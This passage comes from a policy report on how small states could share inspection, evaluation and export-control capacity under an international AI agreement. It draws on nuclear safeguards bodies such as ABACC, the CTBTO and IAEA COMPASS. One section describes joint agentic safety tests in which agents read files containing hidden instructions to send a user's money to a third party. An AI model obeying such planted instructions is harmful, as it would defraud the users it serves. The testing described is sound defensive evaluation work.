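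Rented computing is the hardest difference to deal with. A training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, a company could rent that much abroad for about $700,000, even if its own country had no AI chips. Nuclear safeguards agreements also cover activities under a state's control anywhere in the world, but a state that uses uranium normally has to keep the material somewhere. For rented computing, the best evidence is in the host country, held by the cloud provider that checks its customers.

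A state with few chips should therefore have lighter inspection duties, but it should still have to promise to prevent oversized training by its own companies. The state could require any company that rents more than 10²³ operations of computing abroad in a year to report the provider and the purpose. That much computing costs about $70,000 at the same price, so few companies in most of these countries would have to file. The ministry could pass the forms to the inspectorate to compare with the providers' records.

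## Can states share or borrow the capacity they lack?

Even on lighter terms, a state would need two or three officials who understand AI chips, and a state with a couple of ordinary data centres would need a full registry and inspectors. Small states could share some of this work. In the nuclear field, neighbouring states run inspectorates together, a central office analyses monitoring data for a whole treaty, and individual states host single stations in a worldwide network.

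### Neighbours that inspect each other

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil founded a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It applies one set of accounting rules to 75 facilities. Inspectors from each country check sites in the other, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). They work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and the agency calls them up for particular missions. In 2024 it used 55 of its 100 inspectors for 112 inspections and 61 visits to check facility designs. That took 543 inspector-days, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time posts, on top of a permanent staff of 23.

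The national authorities still license the operators and send ABACC their accounts. The two countries split its costs equally. Each appoints two of the four members of the commission that supervises the agency, so neither can outvote the other. If one country seriously violates the founding agreement, the other may suspend or end it.

Two neighbours might also agree to overlook each other's violations. IAEA inspections of the same facilities help guard against this. The IAEA and ABACC share cameras and measuring equipment to save work, but each draws its own conclusions.

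The European Union pools more. Under the Euratom treaty, in force since 1958, the European Commission itself must ensure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material (background in IEU Monitoring, 2025). Operators declare their sites' technical characteristics and planned activities to the Commission and keep accounts under its rules. The EU budget pays for the Commission's inspectors. The Commission can penalise an operator that breaks the rules, even by taking away its nuclear material, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes. If an operator refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission can obtain an order from the court's president, but the national authorities must then secure access for the inspectors.

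Changing common rules can be slow. The Commission proposed its latest safeguards regulation in December 2023, and the new rules took effect in July 2025. A regional AI authority would need a faster way to update technical details such as the conversion table for new chips.

A state can also lose shared capacity by leaving the group that provides it. The United Kingdom left Euratom in 2020 and had to set up its own safeguards system. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation now enforces national regulations and reported carrying out 26 on-site inspections in a recent period.

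A regional inspectorate for AI chips could save small states a good deal of money. Suppose ten neighbouring states have two data centres each and want inspectors to check 59 racks at every site each quarter. A pair of inspectors needs about four working days per check, so a state that employed its own pair would have only 32 days of work a year for them. A regional authority could do all the checks with two pairs instead of ten, and still have time for travel.

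Malaysia and Singapore would be natural candidates to share inspectors. In the Megaspeed case, investigators in each country lacked evidence held abroad. Joint inspectors could compare purchases in one country with racks in the other, though Malaysia would first have to start recording chip imports. The inspectors should probably not come from the data-centre industry, because an engineer who inspected a competitor might learn its secrets.

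### One office that analyses data for everyone

The 187 signatories of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests have built most of its monitoring system through a preparatory body in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO. More than 300 facilities monitor the ground, the sea and the air for shock waves, or sample the air for radioactive material, and send their data to the CTBTO's International Data Centre. The treaty is still not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia.

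Computers at the centre combine signals from different stations and issue automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Analysts publish a corrected list within two days. Evidence that an explosion was nuclear can take longer, because the wind may take days or weeks to carry radioactive material to a station.

The centre gives every member the raw data and the analysis for free, and leaves each government to judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. A government that disputes the analysis can redo it. Once the treaty is in force, members will also be able to ask each other for clarification and request an on-site inspection.

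Governments therefore still need someone who can read the data. More than 100 national data centres and tsunami warning centres are connected to the network, and many of the national centres are part of an existing earthquake or radiation agency. For states without this expertise, the CTBTO provides training and a software package called "NDC in a box". Since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or revive a national centre, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

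The organisation's 2025 budget was about $139 million, and 103 of its 325 staff worked in the data centre division. Members contribute on a scale based on the UN's, under which the poorest states pay 0.001 per cent of the budget. That is about $1,400 a year, far less than one analyst costs. But members had paid only about 84 per cent of their 2025 contributions by the end of the year, down from about 94 per cent a year earlier. An AI inspectorate would need reserves to keep working when large contributors paid late.

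A similar centre for AI could compare the chip registers of all members, which no national office could do alone. For example, if a country could not account for 150 chips, the centre might find 120 of their serial numbers in a neighbour's register. The two governments would then have to explain why the export of those 120 chips was not recorded, and would only need to look for the other 30.

Chip registers are more sensitive than earthquake readings because they show where companies and armies keep their hardware, so an AI centre could not send all its raw data to every member as the CTBTO does. It could report a match only to the two governments involved, but other members would then have to trust its work. Letting experts from rival states rerun the comparison inside the centre would solve part of this problem.

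### Hosting one part of the system

The complete test-ban network will have 337 stations and laboratories in 89 countries. A host provides a site and usually an operator, and lets the CTBTO bring in equipment. The common budget covers most stations, but hosts normally pay to run auxiliary seismic stations, which supply data only on request. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help poorer hosts with these. Digital signatures and time stamps make it harder for a host to alter the data unnoticed. Other members can also compare a suspicious reading with those from other stations.

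Hosting needs little scientific expertise, but the government does have to deal with paperwork. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed an agreement that, among other things, exempts the equipment from taxes and customs duties, and 42 of those agreements are in force. Hosts can also drop out. In February 2025 Sri Lanka said it could not host the CTBTO's next large inspection exercise, which the organisation moved to Namibia and postponed to 2026.

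A state with few AI chips could host a timing server for location checks. Vietnam, for example, would be a useful place for one because it is near southern China. A state with a reliable power supply could host the trusted computer cluster on which inspectors rerun parts of a declared job. Either arrangement would give a small state something to offer in return for help with inspections and analysis, but no single host should be able to stop the system by switching off a machine.

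### Sharing model evaluations

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, already works as a shared evaluator. The AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, so the 27 member states do not each need a frontier laboratory. The EU budget pays for this work, and developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in EU courts. But the Act leaves most other AI systems to national regulators, which many member states have been slow to appoint.

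The British institute has no such legal right. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing for the second time in a month.

Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have published three joint tests. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second in February 2025, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents and involved every member except the United States.

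*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members divided the work in the third round. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led tests on hacking. Singapore's tests used 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. In some, an agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a third party. The tools were simulated, so no money could move.

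Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Singapore ran the main tests and wrote guides for marking the results. Other members translated the tasks and had people check the judge models' verdicts. When a person and a judge model disagreed, the person's verdict counted towards the score. Kenya also wrote ten new fraud tasks, and France and South Korea ran variations of their own.

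The exercise was meant to improve testing methods more than to rate the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Evaluators who relied on the judges alone could have reported wrong safety scores in these languages. Kenya's Kiswahili speakers therefore contributed a skill that a bigger computing budget would not have replaced.

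But helping with a test does not give an institute the ability to run one. Adan and colleagues coded each institute's role in all three rounds and found that the leaders always ran the models. Kenya and Canada had no documented role in running models in any round, and the records do not show whether either wanted one. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but the public record shows no dedicated computing power.

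The study also examined twelve African evaluation projects. When African researchers designed an evaluation but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access it needed, they were at most partly independent. This is partly because the study defines independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests. The recommendation is still sound: organisers should give every participant direct access to the models and let each lead at least one part of the test.

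Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after the July 2025 round. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers the settings and scoring rules that make evaluations comparable. Common rules like these could help American and Chinese evaluators resolve a disagreement caused by allowing a model different numbers of tokens. But China is not a member, and nobody has yet imposed sanctions on the basis of a joint test, so the network's experience provides little evidence of how rivals would handle a disputed result.

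Cooperation between neighbours may be easier to arrange. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with about 30 participants. Participants can learn methods at such a workshop without having to agree on a verdict about any model.

A treaty could go further and fund a permanent evaluation team. Testing unreleased frontier models would cost $60.7 million a year by the earlier estimate, or an average of $1.2 million for each of 50 members. That is slightly less than the cost of a five-person national team at international salaries. If members paid twice as much, they could also fund a second team from different countries to repeat disputed tests.

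### Would rivals trust Australia?

The Lowy Institute article of September 2026 proposes that Australia develop methods for verifying an AI agreement. The government would fund a research programme planned jointly by its AI Safety Institute and the office that oversees its nuclear and chemical treaty duties. Nothing currently connects the two. Universities, start-ups and data-centre operators could take part, and data centres could volunteer to try out monitoring equipment. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, so researchers could test whether power measurements still reveal AI training in a full-sized working facility.

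One reason to trust Australia is that it has no frontier AI company to favour or to supply with rivals' secrets. Another is its diplomatic record. In the 1996 test-ban negotiations, decisions needed consensus, so one country could block the treaty. Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it.

Because Australia is an American ally, China would have reason to fear that anything an Australian inspector saw would reach Washington through the two countries' intelligence cooperation. Australia also has an agreement with Anthropic, which it could put at risk by criticising an American developer. The Lowy Institute article suggests that Australia could still be a credible contributor to a multilateral body.

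Other candidates for a neutral party have the same problem. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for projects worth about $10 million in total, suggests that middle powers could serve as independent evaluators and neutral parties in verification. Of the ten countries it gives as examples of middle powers, all but Switzerland and Singapore are formal military allies of the United States. The evaluation network isn't neutral either, since NIST (2026) says the American institute will use it to advocate for US interests.

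Neutrality is not always necessary, however. Under ABACC, inspectors from Argentina and Brazil check each other's countries, so they have no reason to hide violations. The test-ban data centre lets governments that distrust each other analyse the same readings. Australia could therefore do useful research on verification without being neutral, provided that American and Chinese experts could both repeat its experiments. But it would be a poor choice as the sole judge of a dispute between the United States and China. A mixed team that included inspectors from a country China trusts would be more convincing.

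### What each state still has to do itself

States can share analysis, evaluation and training quite easily, because these depend mainly on skilled people and equipment. ABACC trained 51 inspectors in 2024 through four courses and two workshops, a programme that would be inefficient for one small country to run alone. Tasks that depend on a state's legal authority over people and property are much harder to share.

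| Task | Who could do it | What each state still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare chip registers | Central office | Staff to compile the national register and correct errors |
| Count chips in racks | Regional inspectors | A law that requires owners to admit them |
| Evaluate frontier models | Two shared teams | Access to an expert who can question the results |
| Train inspectors | Regional or central courses | Staff to send, and salaries that keep them |
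| Force entry to a site | National police or courts | Powers that work within the agreement's deadlines |
| Prosecute smugglers | National prosecutors and courts | Criminal offences and usable evidence |
| Answer complaints | National authority | A named official who can give other agencies instructions |

A treaty can give foreign inspectors a right of access, but the state has to enforce that right against an uncooperative owner. The MIRI draft allows 24 hours for access to a suspected site. If a country's courts take a week to issue a warrant, even a well-trained regional team could not get in before the deadline.

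Prosecution is also hard to share. Regional inspectors might find smuggled chips in a warehouse and match their serial numbers to a foreign seller's records, but national officers would have to seize the chips and arrest the suspects. If the officers lacked these powers, the smugglers could move the chips before the inspectors' next visit. Prosecutors would also need a law allowing them to use the inspectors' evidence in court.

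## How does the IAEA help states meet their safeguards duties, and does it work?

A state can take on treaty duties before it has the staff or laws to carry them out. This often happens in nuclear safeguards, and it would happen in an AI agreement that let states in early, as Chayes and Chayes would advise. Tajikistan brought its safeguards agreement and additional protocol into force in 2004, and the IAEA was still running a national training course there in 2018, according to Mutluer's *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*. The IAEA reported that Bolivia's additional protocol took effect between July 2023 and June 2024. The agency did not finish reviewing the country's safeguards system until March 2025.

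### The national authority and its gaps

A national safeguards authority records the nuclear material that the country receives, produces and ships, reports the totals to the IAEA, and makes sure that inspectors can enter the sites. Aparo, Derrough and colleagues (2021) explain in *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-building Initiative For SSACs And SRAs (COMPASS)* that this requires a body in charge, a legal framework, accounting procedures, and enough money and technical skill to use them.

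Many states lack some of these. The IAEA's *Progress brief* on its main assistance programme lists limited laws and too little expertise and money, and adds that some authorities have no power to oversee the accounting properly. This lack of power can undermine the rest, because the material is held by operators such as power stations, mines and universities. If the law does not oblige an operator to show its records, the authority can only pass on what the operator chooses to tell it.

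The missing expertise can be very basic. Officials have to know, for example, that uranium counts as nuclear material and that the radioactive cobalt in a hospital's cancer-treatment machine does not. Several governments told researchers they needed help with basics like these before anything more advanced.

### From a review to a work plan

Help often starts with an advisory mission called ISSAS, which the IAEA sends only if a state asks. After a preparatory visit, a team of IAEA staff and outside experts reads the country's laws and procedures, interviews officials and watches how people do the work. In Cameroon in July 2024, for example, a team visited a site in the port city of Douala that handles nuclear material outside any reactor or fuel plant. After each mission, the team writes a report and agrees an action plan with the government. The report is confidential, according to Yamada's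 *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance*. Since 2021, states have also been able to assess themselves first, using published criteria. Bangladesh was the first to do so, in 2022.

The review covers six areas. The questions in the table are examples of what a reviewer might ask.

| Area | Example of a question | Help that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | Can the authority punish an operator that does not report? | IAEA lawyers review drafts |
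| Accounting and reporting | Do the operators' figures add up to the national total? | Training, written procedures |
| Export and import controls | Does customs tell the authority about shipments? | Advice from a partner state |
| Information systems | Can staff find last year's reports? | Software, computers, user support |
| National inspections and IAEA access | Has the authority ever inspected the site itself? | Practice inspections, measuring devices |
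| Money, recruitment and training | Who takes over if the chief accountant resigns? | National training plan, visits abroad |

For states in the main assistance programme, the findings go into a work plan with a timetable and progress indicators, which the government must approve. The IAEA then looks for up to three partner states with suitable experience. A partner might host a visit, teach a course or comment on draft regulations, and some also give money.

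### COMPASS

The IAEA offered most of these services separately for years. In September 2020 it combined them in a programme called COMPASS, which gives a few states at a time several years of help. According to *COMPASS*, the IAEA's summary of the pilot, the agency carried out 96 activities in seven states by March 2023, or about 14 each. The IAEA also reported that officials from the pilot states attended a seminar in November 2022 that included a tour of Zwentendorf, an Austrian nuclear power station that never operated and is now used for training.

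| | Pilot, 2020–2023 | First regular cycle, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States | Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Uzbekistan | Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon, Ghana |
| Activities | 96 in total | 16 in 2024; 20 in the year to June 2025 |
| Partners | 14 states and the European Commission in 2022 | 18 states and the European Commission in 2025 |
| Results the IAEA reported | New laws, regulations or procedures; better technical abilities | Regulations reviewed, staff trained, one practice inspection |

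The two activity figures for the regular cycle cover periods that overlap by six months, so they cannot be added together. At 20 activities a year, each of the four states would receive about 15 over the three years, much the same as in the pilot.

Eight of the 16 activities in the first year were preparatory: opening events and meetings with individual governments. Of the other eight, five were for Bangladesh and three for Ghana. Bangladesh's included a joint review of its regulations, accounting training for its nuclear regulator and a practice inspection at its Rooppur nuclear power station. Ghana received help with its nuclear law and with writing procedures. Bolivia and Cameroon received none, although Cameroon did get its advisory mission that year. Bolivia's mission came 14 months into the three-year cycle.

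Bangladesh may have received more partly because it had the most to prepare for, with a power station to put under safeguards. But it also had a head start, since its advisory mission was in 2022 and officials already knew what they wanted to fix. Holding every mission before the cycle begins would leave more of the three years for the work itself.

Money is another constraint. The IAEA made COMPASS a regular service in 2024 but still pays for it mainly from voluntary contributions. Nine states had contributed by early 2025, including Saudi Arabia, which had received help in the pilot. By June 2025 the IAEA listed 17 states and the European Commission as partners, and Saudi Arabia was no longer among them.

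In June 2026 the European Union told the IAEA's board that the network of partners was growing, but it counted eight EU members, no more than the IAEA had listed a year earlier. That November Massimo Aparo, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, announced that the first regular cycle was complete, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Xinhua reported no results for the four states. The IAEA has promised a final report on the cycle and plans a longer-term evaluation of whether the improvements last.

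### How strong is the evidence?

The IAEA's most concrete claim is that the pilot led to new "laws, regulations and/or procedures" across the seven states. That wording leaves open how many states passed a law. This matters because an office can adopt a procedure in a week, while a law that gives it power over operators may take years to pass.

Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an official in Malaysia's atomic energy department, called COMPASS a "game changer" and said that in two years it had helped the department review regulations, write technical guidelines and licence conditions, and train staff. An outsider could check whether these documents exist and whether operators follow them. Her praise is weaker evidence, because her department received the help and the IAEA chose to publish what she said.

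Six months after the COMPASS pilot ended, Saudi Arabia announced that it would give up its small quantities protocol. COMPASS may well have made that easier, but the country's research reactor was nearly finished, so the government would have had to prepare for inspections even without the programme.

The IAEA also reviews each state's progress every quarter against the indicators in its work plan, and the division that runs COMPASS sends a summary of these reviews to its own director. This is a sensible way to notice that a course is late, but not an independent assessment of whether it helped. Outsiders can't use the advisory missions to assess this either, because the reports are confidential and repeat visits were very rare. From the programme's start in 2004 to 2021, the IAEA carried out 24 missions in 23 countries, so only one country can have had a second.

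A better test would measure whether states send accurate reports on time. Much of the data should already exist, because the IAEA receives those reports and uses a questionnaire to help assess how well national systems perform. Evaluators would also need to compare COMPASS states with similar states outside the programme. For example, a COMPASS state might send 60 per cent of its reports on time before the programme and 90 per cent afterwards. If similar states without COMPASS went from 60 to 80 per cent in the same years, perhaps because they had started to file online, the programme could account for only 10 of the 30 percentage points.

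Even then, four states are too few to show that COMPASS works. If a state's reporting were equally likely to get better or worse without help, all four would improve by luck one time in 16. Combining both cycles would give stronger evidence, because nine or more of 11 states would improve by luck only about 3 per cent of the time. But governments that agree to take part may already be more willing to reform than those that don't, so their reporting might have improved without help.

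The evidence so far suggests that COMPASS probably helped states write rules and train people. There is much less evidence on whether the accounts became more reliable, or whether they stayed that way after the visits ended.

### What moved governments to act

Training is little use to a government that sees no reason to change. *Understanding States' Experience in Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) reports on a study of why governments do change, carried out in 2022 and 2023 by two research organisations, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and VERTIC. They interviewed officials from 17 states that had recently brought a safeguards agreement or additional protocol closer to entering into force, or had updated or given up a small quantities protocol.

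Most of the states wanted better access to civilian nuclear technology. Benin, for example, wanted radiotherapy for cancer patients, so it brought its safeguards agreement into force, set up a regulator and passed a nuclear law. Most also wanted to show that they took non-proliferation seriously, some to calm other states' suspicions and others to set an example.

Some governments simply did not know what to do. Cameroon set up a radiation authority in 2007 and already had an additional protocol, but did not know how to update its small quantities protocol. It did so in 2019, after a letter from the head of the IAEA and an explanation of the procedure at the agency's annual conference. That help was enough, and it cost a tiny fraction of what a three-year programme costs.

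Reminders can also work where earlier letters went unanswered. Officials told the researchers that a very small office may not have replied only because nobody has had time, and many of them valued regular prompting, even at the risk of nagging.

Other governments got further by using bodies they already had. Guinea-Bissau gave safeguards work to its commission for carrying out UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Such a commission already brings several ministries together, so a small country does not have to negotiate a new one. It works best if it meets regularly and can reach a minister.

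These interviews are good evidence of what officials thought had mattered, but weaker evidence of what would persuade other governments to act, because every state in the sample had acted. Many states that did nothing may also want radiotherapy or a good reputation, so researchers would have to interview them too to find out what made the difference. Still, the Benin case suggests that offers of help work better when they include something the country already wants. Officials in states with little or no nuclear material need to know what they would gain from safeguards.

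### When the trained official leaves

Several officials said that help has to continue after an agreement takes effect, partly because trained people leave. The IAEA's board approved an additional protocol for Sri Lanka in 2018. In 2019 the legal expert working on the necessary legislation resigned and moved abroad. Lack of money and the pandemic kept the government from hiring a successor, and whoever is eventually hired will have to learn nuclear law from the beginning.

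Small offices are especially exposed. As an invented example, take an office with three trained people, each with a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year. After five years, the chance that a particular one is still there is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The chance that all three have gone is

(1 − 0.8⁵)³ ≈ 0.30.

For an office with only one trained person, it is 67 per cent. An office can therefore lose the skills gained from a single round of training, however good, within a few years, and an evaluation at the end of the programme would be too early to detect this.

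Getting people trained can be difficult. Officials from Saint Lucia said that staff often struggled to get permission to be away for even a few days for a course in Vienna. People from countries with few foreign embassies may have to travel to another country to apply for a visa, wait there until it arrives, and fly home before leaving for the course. Mayhew recommends holding more training in the region or in the country itself, as the IAEA did for Bangladesh's regulator.

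Mayhew also suggests putting safety, security and safeguards under one regulator, housed in an existing ministry until the country can support an independent one. This would spare a poor country the cost of three separate offices. But a single resignation could weaken all three fields, and a regulator inside a ministry may find it hard to act against a site that the ministry runs.

Good records can reduce the disruption when an official leaves. The IAEA's online portal for declarations, which 127 states had joined by June 2025, keeps a history of each state's correspondence with the agency, so a new employee can at least see what their predecessor sent and what the IAEA asked for. Software for preparing declarations helps similarly, though officials wanted one system for all nuclear and radioactive material instead of two or three databases.

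States can also send people to the IAEA for longer. Its traineeship for young professionals lasts nine months and took eight people in 2024. Mayhew proposes more temporary posts at the agency for staff from countries with weak systems, provided they go home after a fixed period. Without that condition, the posts could make the staffing problem worse.

### Eleven states in six years

COMPASS covered 11 states between September 2020 and the end of 2026, while 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. Most of those 191 states do not need three years of help, and some are partners that provide it, so comparing the two numbers overstates how far behind the programme is.

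There is no published count of the states that need this help. As a rough guide, about 24 states with small quantities protocols had no safeguards contact at the end of 2021. COMPASS would take 18 years to reach them all at four states every three years, or about ten years at the pilot's pace.

States with new safeguards agreements add to the queue for COMPASS. Timor-Leste brought its agreement into force in the year to June 2025, and Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. None of the three has been in a COMPASS cycle. Three new states in two years is a slightly faster rate than the four in three years that COMPASS takes on, but few states are left to join the queue this way. In June 2025 only three members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still had to bring the required agreement into force, and Guinea and Somalia have since done so, leaving one.

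The IAEA reaches many more countries with shorter courses. In 2021 it trained just over 200 experts from 50 states. In the year to June 2025 it trained more than 358 from 147 states, so the average fell from about four people per country to between two and three. Its online learning platform grew from about 1,000 registered users in 2022 to more than 14,800, though these figures don't measure how many people finished a course. In the year to June 2025, IAEA experts also took part in 18 events run by an American safeguards programme, and in regional events hosted by Finland's nuclear regulator and the African Commission on Nuclear Energy.

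A short course can teach an official how to fill in a report, but giving the official's office the power to demand figures from a mine or a power station takes a new law and usually many meetings with people outside the office. The long programme is therefore best kept for states with substantial nuclear activities, or firm plans for them, whose authorities are still weak. For a country with a few kilograms of uranium and no named contact, the better first step is probably to do what worked in Cameroon, which was to send a letter, explain the procedure clearly, and send a second letter if nobody replies.

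## What aid would an AI agreement have to offer, and who would pay?

A letter and a clear explanation were enough for Cameroon because it only had to update one document. Under an AI agreement, even a state with few chips would have to do more. It would need a registry law, a search for clusters and somebody to answer complaints. The table matches the likely gaps with forms of help. The times are estimates for a small country whose government wants to act.

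| Gap | Help | Time needed | After donors leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to declare chips or admit inspectors | Model law and a drafting adviser | Weeks for a draft, one to three years to pass it | The law stays, but someone must update its thresholds |
| No usable chip register | Registry software with a conversion table for chips | Three to six months | Lasts if the inspectorate hosts and updates it |
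| Customs officers cannot recognise an AI server | Training at ports, with real servers | One week a course, repeated yearly | Fades as officers change jobs |
| Nobody has inspected a data centre | Inspectors on secondment (a temporary loan of staff) | Six months to two years | Lasts if each visitor trains a successor |
| Nobody can question a model evaluation | Fellowship at an AI institute | Six to twelve months | Lasts if the fellow comes home and stays |
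| No means of repeating a test | Shared test tools | A few weeks | Out of date within months without new tests |

Export control laws should come first, because even trained customs officers can't stop a shipment without the legal power to detain it. They are also the slowest part to put in place. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to maintain export controls since 2004, but by March 2026 only six of the 11 members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian group, had passed national export control laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

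A model law, a draft that each country adapts, would save some of that time and help small ministries avoid some mistakes. In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic references turned out to be fabricated (SAIIA, *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, 2026). This happened in one of Africa's largest economies, so a smaller ministry would probably welcome a text that lawyers had already checked.

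### What AI aid pays for now

Most AI aid is meant to help countries use AI. In July 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. According to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), over two to four years the fund would help the least prepared countries reach a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, as well as adopt a national strategy and take part in international work.

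UN News (2026) reported that Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a Global AI Fund in February 2026. In July he promised recommendations soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The fund was still a proposal when he spoke at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, according to allAfrica (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so raising the money will fall to his successor.

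At the same summit, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include independent evaluation of advanced models and help for every country to apply the rules. That help is closer to what a verifiable agreement needs than the fund is, but so far it is only a proposal.

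A UN-supported network for sharing AI expertise is further along. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* names the first 14 countries to nominate institutions, including China, Kenya, Rwanda and Vietnam. By July 2026, more than 20 countries had done so.

China is also building its own channel, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). It is unclear how much money China will put into the organization and how much of that will go to oversight. Its membership may matter more to an AI agreement than its budget, since some governments might accept inspectors trained by the organization more readily than inspectors trained in Washington.

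National AI institutes mostly help by sharing methods, as in the joint tests that included Kenya. None appears to run a grant programme for poorer states. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI comes closer to oversight by working on evaluation methods and assessing AI in healthcare, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*.

There appears to be no published breakdown of AI aid by purpose, but it clearly favours building and using AI over overseeing it. Four of the six elements of the UN's minimum capacity are for building or using AI. The other two, a national strategy and international work, could cover oversight, but nothing on the list would directly fund a chip registry or a customs officer. In early 2025 a summit in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, about 1,500 times what the main American export control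 programme received in its latest budget. This comparison overstates AI aid, because several such announcements do not identify where the money will come from, according to the UN report.

Some of this aid could still help with verification. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI counted the ability to evaluate and govern AI as part of a country's capacity, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. It recommended tests written with native speakers, because models' safeguards can be easier to bypass in some languages. People who learn to run such tests could later question an evaluation of a frontier model, though they would need other training to find a hidden cluster.

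The UN report also describes a German course that teaches officials to assess algorithms and write rules for buying AI. According to the report, more than 87 per cent of graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what happened in countries that sent nobody, and a country can have a strategy without anyone enforcing it.

### Two channels for export enforcement

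Resolution 1540 has a matching service. A state that needs help sends a request to the Security Council's 1540 Committee, which looks for a government or organisation willing to provide it. In 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations were offering help, but the committee received only five new requests, according to its *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025).

More than five states may have needed help, since some ask a donor directly and others lack the staff to apply. The committee updated its procedure in November 2024 to speed up responses, but its briefing didn't include how many requests led to help. An AI agreement should therefore begin by offering each state aid based on its test results, instead of waiting for a well-written application. The state could accept or change the offer.

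The committee has done better at getting governments to name someone responsible. By March 2026, 157 states had a point of contact for the resolution, and 185 had reported at least once on what they were doing. An AI inspectorate could start by writing to those contacts, since many will already know the customs service and the trade ministry.

Money comes from whichever donors are interested. According to the United Nations record of a Security Council meeting, Germany paid for an April 2026 workshop in Costa Rica that brought together nearly 20 ministries and institutions, and South Korea helped finance a workshop in Nigeria and a course in Ethiopia. In March 2026, UN officials met to discuss sharing costs because donors' budgets were tight. That same month, the committee's group of experts had vacancies, and the Council had not yet appointed the committee's chair for the year.

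The US Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme is more hands-on. It trains border officers and helps governments meet international standards for controlling strategic goods, according to OMB's *Export Control and Related Border Security*. An older State Department description lists five areas of work, starting with laws and regulations.

EXBS has $41.0 million in the latest schedule for a US fund covering the 2025 and 2026 financial years, according to OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*. An earlier revision more than doubled the programme's share, from $18.6 million. A partner country would find it hard to plan a three-year training course around a budget that changes this much.

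In 2026 the programme invited bids for legal work in the Philippines, Cambodia and Malaysia, where weak or incomplete export controls could let advanced technology reach the wrong buyers, according to the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation's *EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support*. In Malaysia, the work could include helping to replace the country's catch-all clause with a law that covers AI chips, though the bid is not limited to chips.

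There is little evidence of results. The White House budget office rated EXBS "Effective" in 2004, which is more than most aid programmes have, but EXBS is also part of the US government, and the rating long predates AI chip smuggling. The follow-up plan asked the programme to use an independent evaluation when assessing countries' needs. Running the test with mislabelled servers before and after a course would give better evidence.

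An AI agreement could not rely on EXBS alone, because the program exists to improve American national security. If American-trained officers stopped a Chinese company's shipment, the company might suspect that Washington had chosen the target. Both sides would more easily accept courses that American and Chinese instructors taught together, using a syllabus the inspectorate had approved.

### Chips in return for joining

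Many governments want computing power more than training courses. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, calls for mandatory transfer of AI technology, accompanied by technical help, in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Participants in the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips. Africa has only about 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, which helps explain the demand.

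Offering chips to attract members is awkward for an agreement that limits AI, because it would have to monitor every chip it supplied.

The size of the problem depends on how members provide the chips. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan computer scientist, put Africa's need at 2.5 million chip-hours a year, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. That is

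2,500,000 / 8,760 ≈ 285 chips

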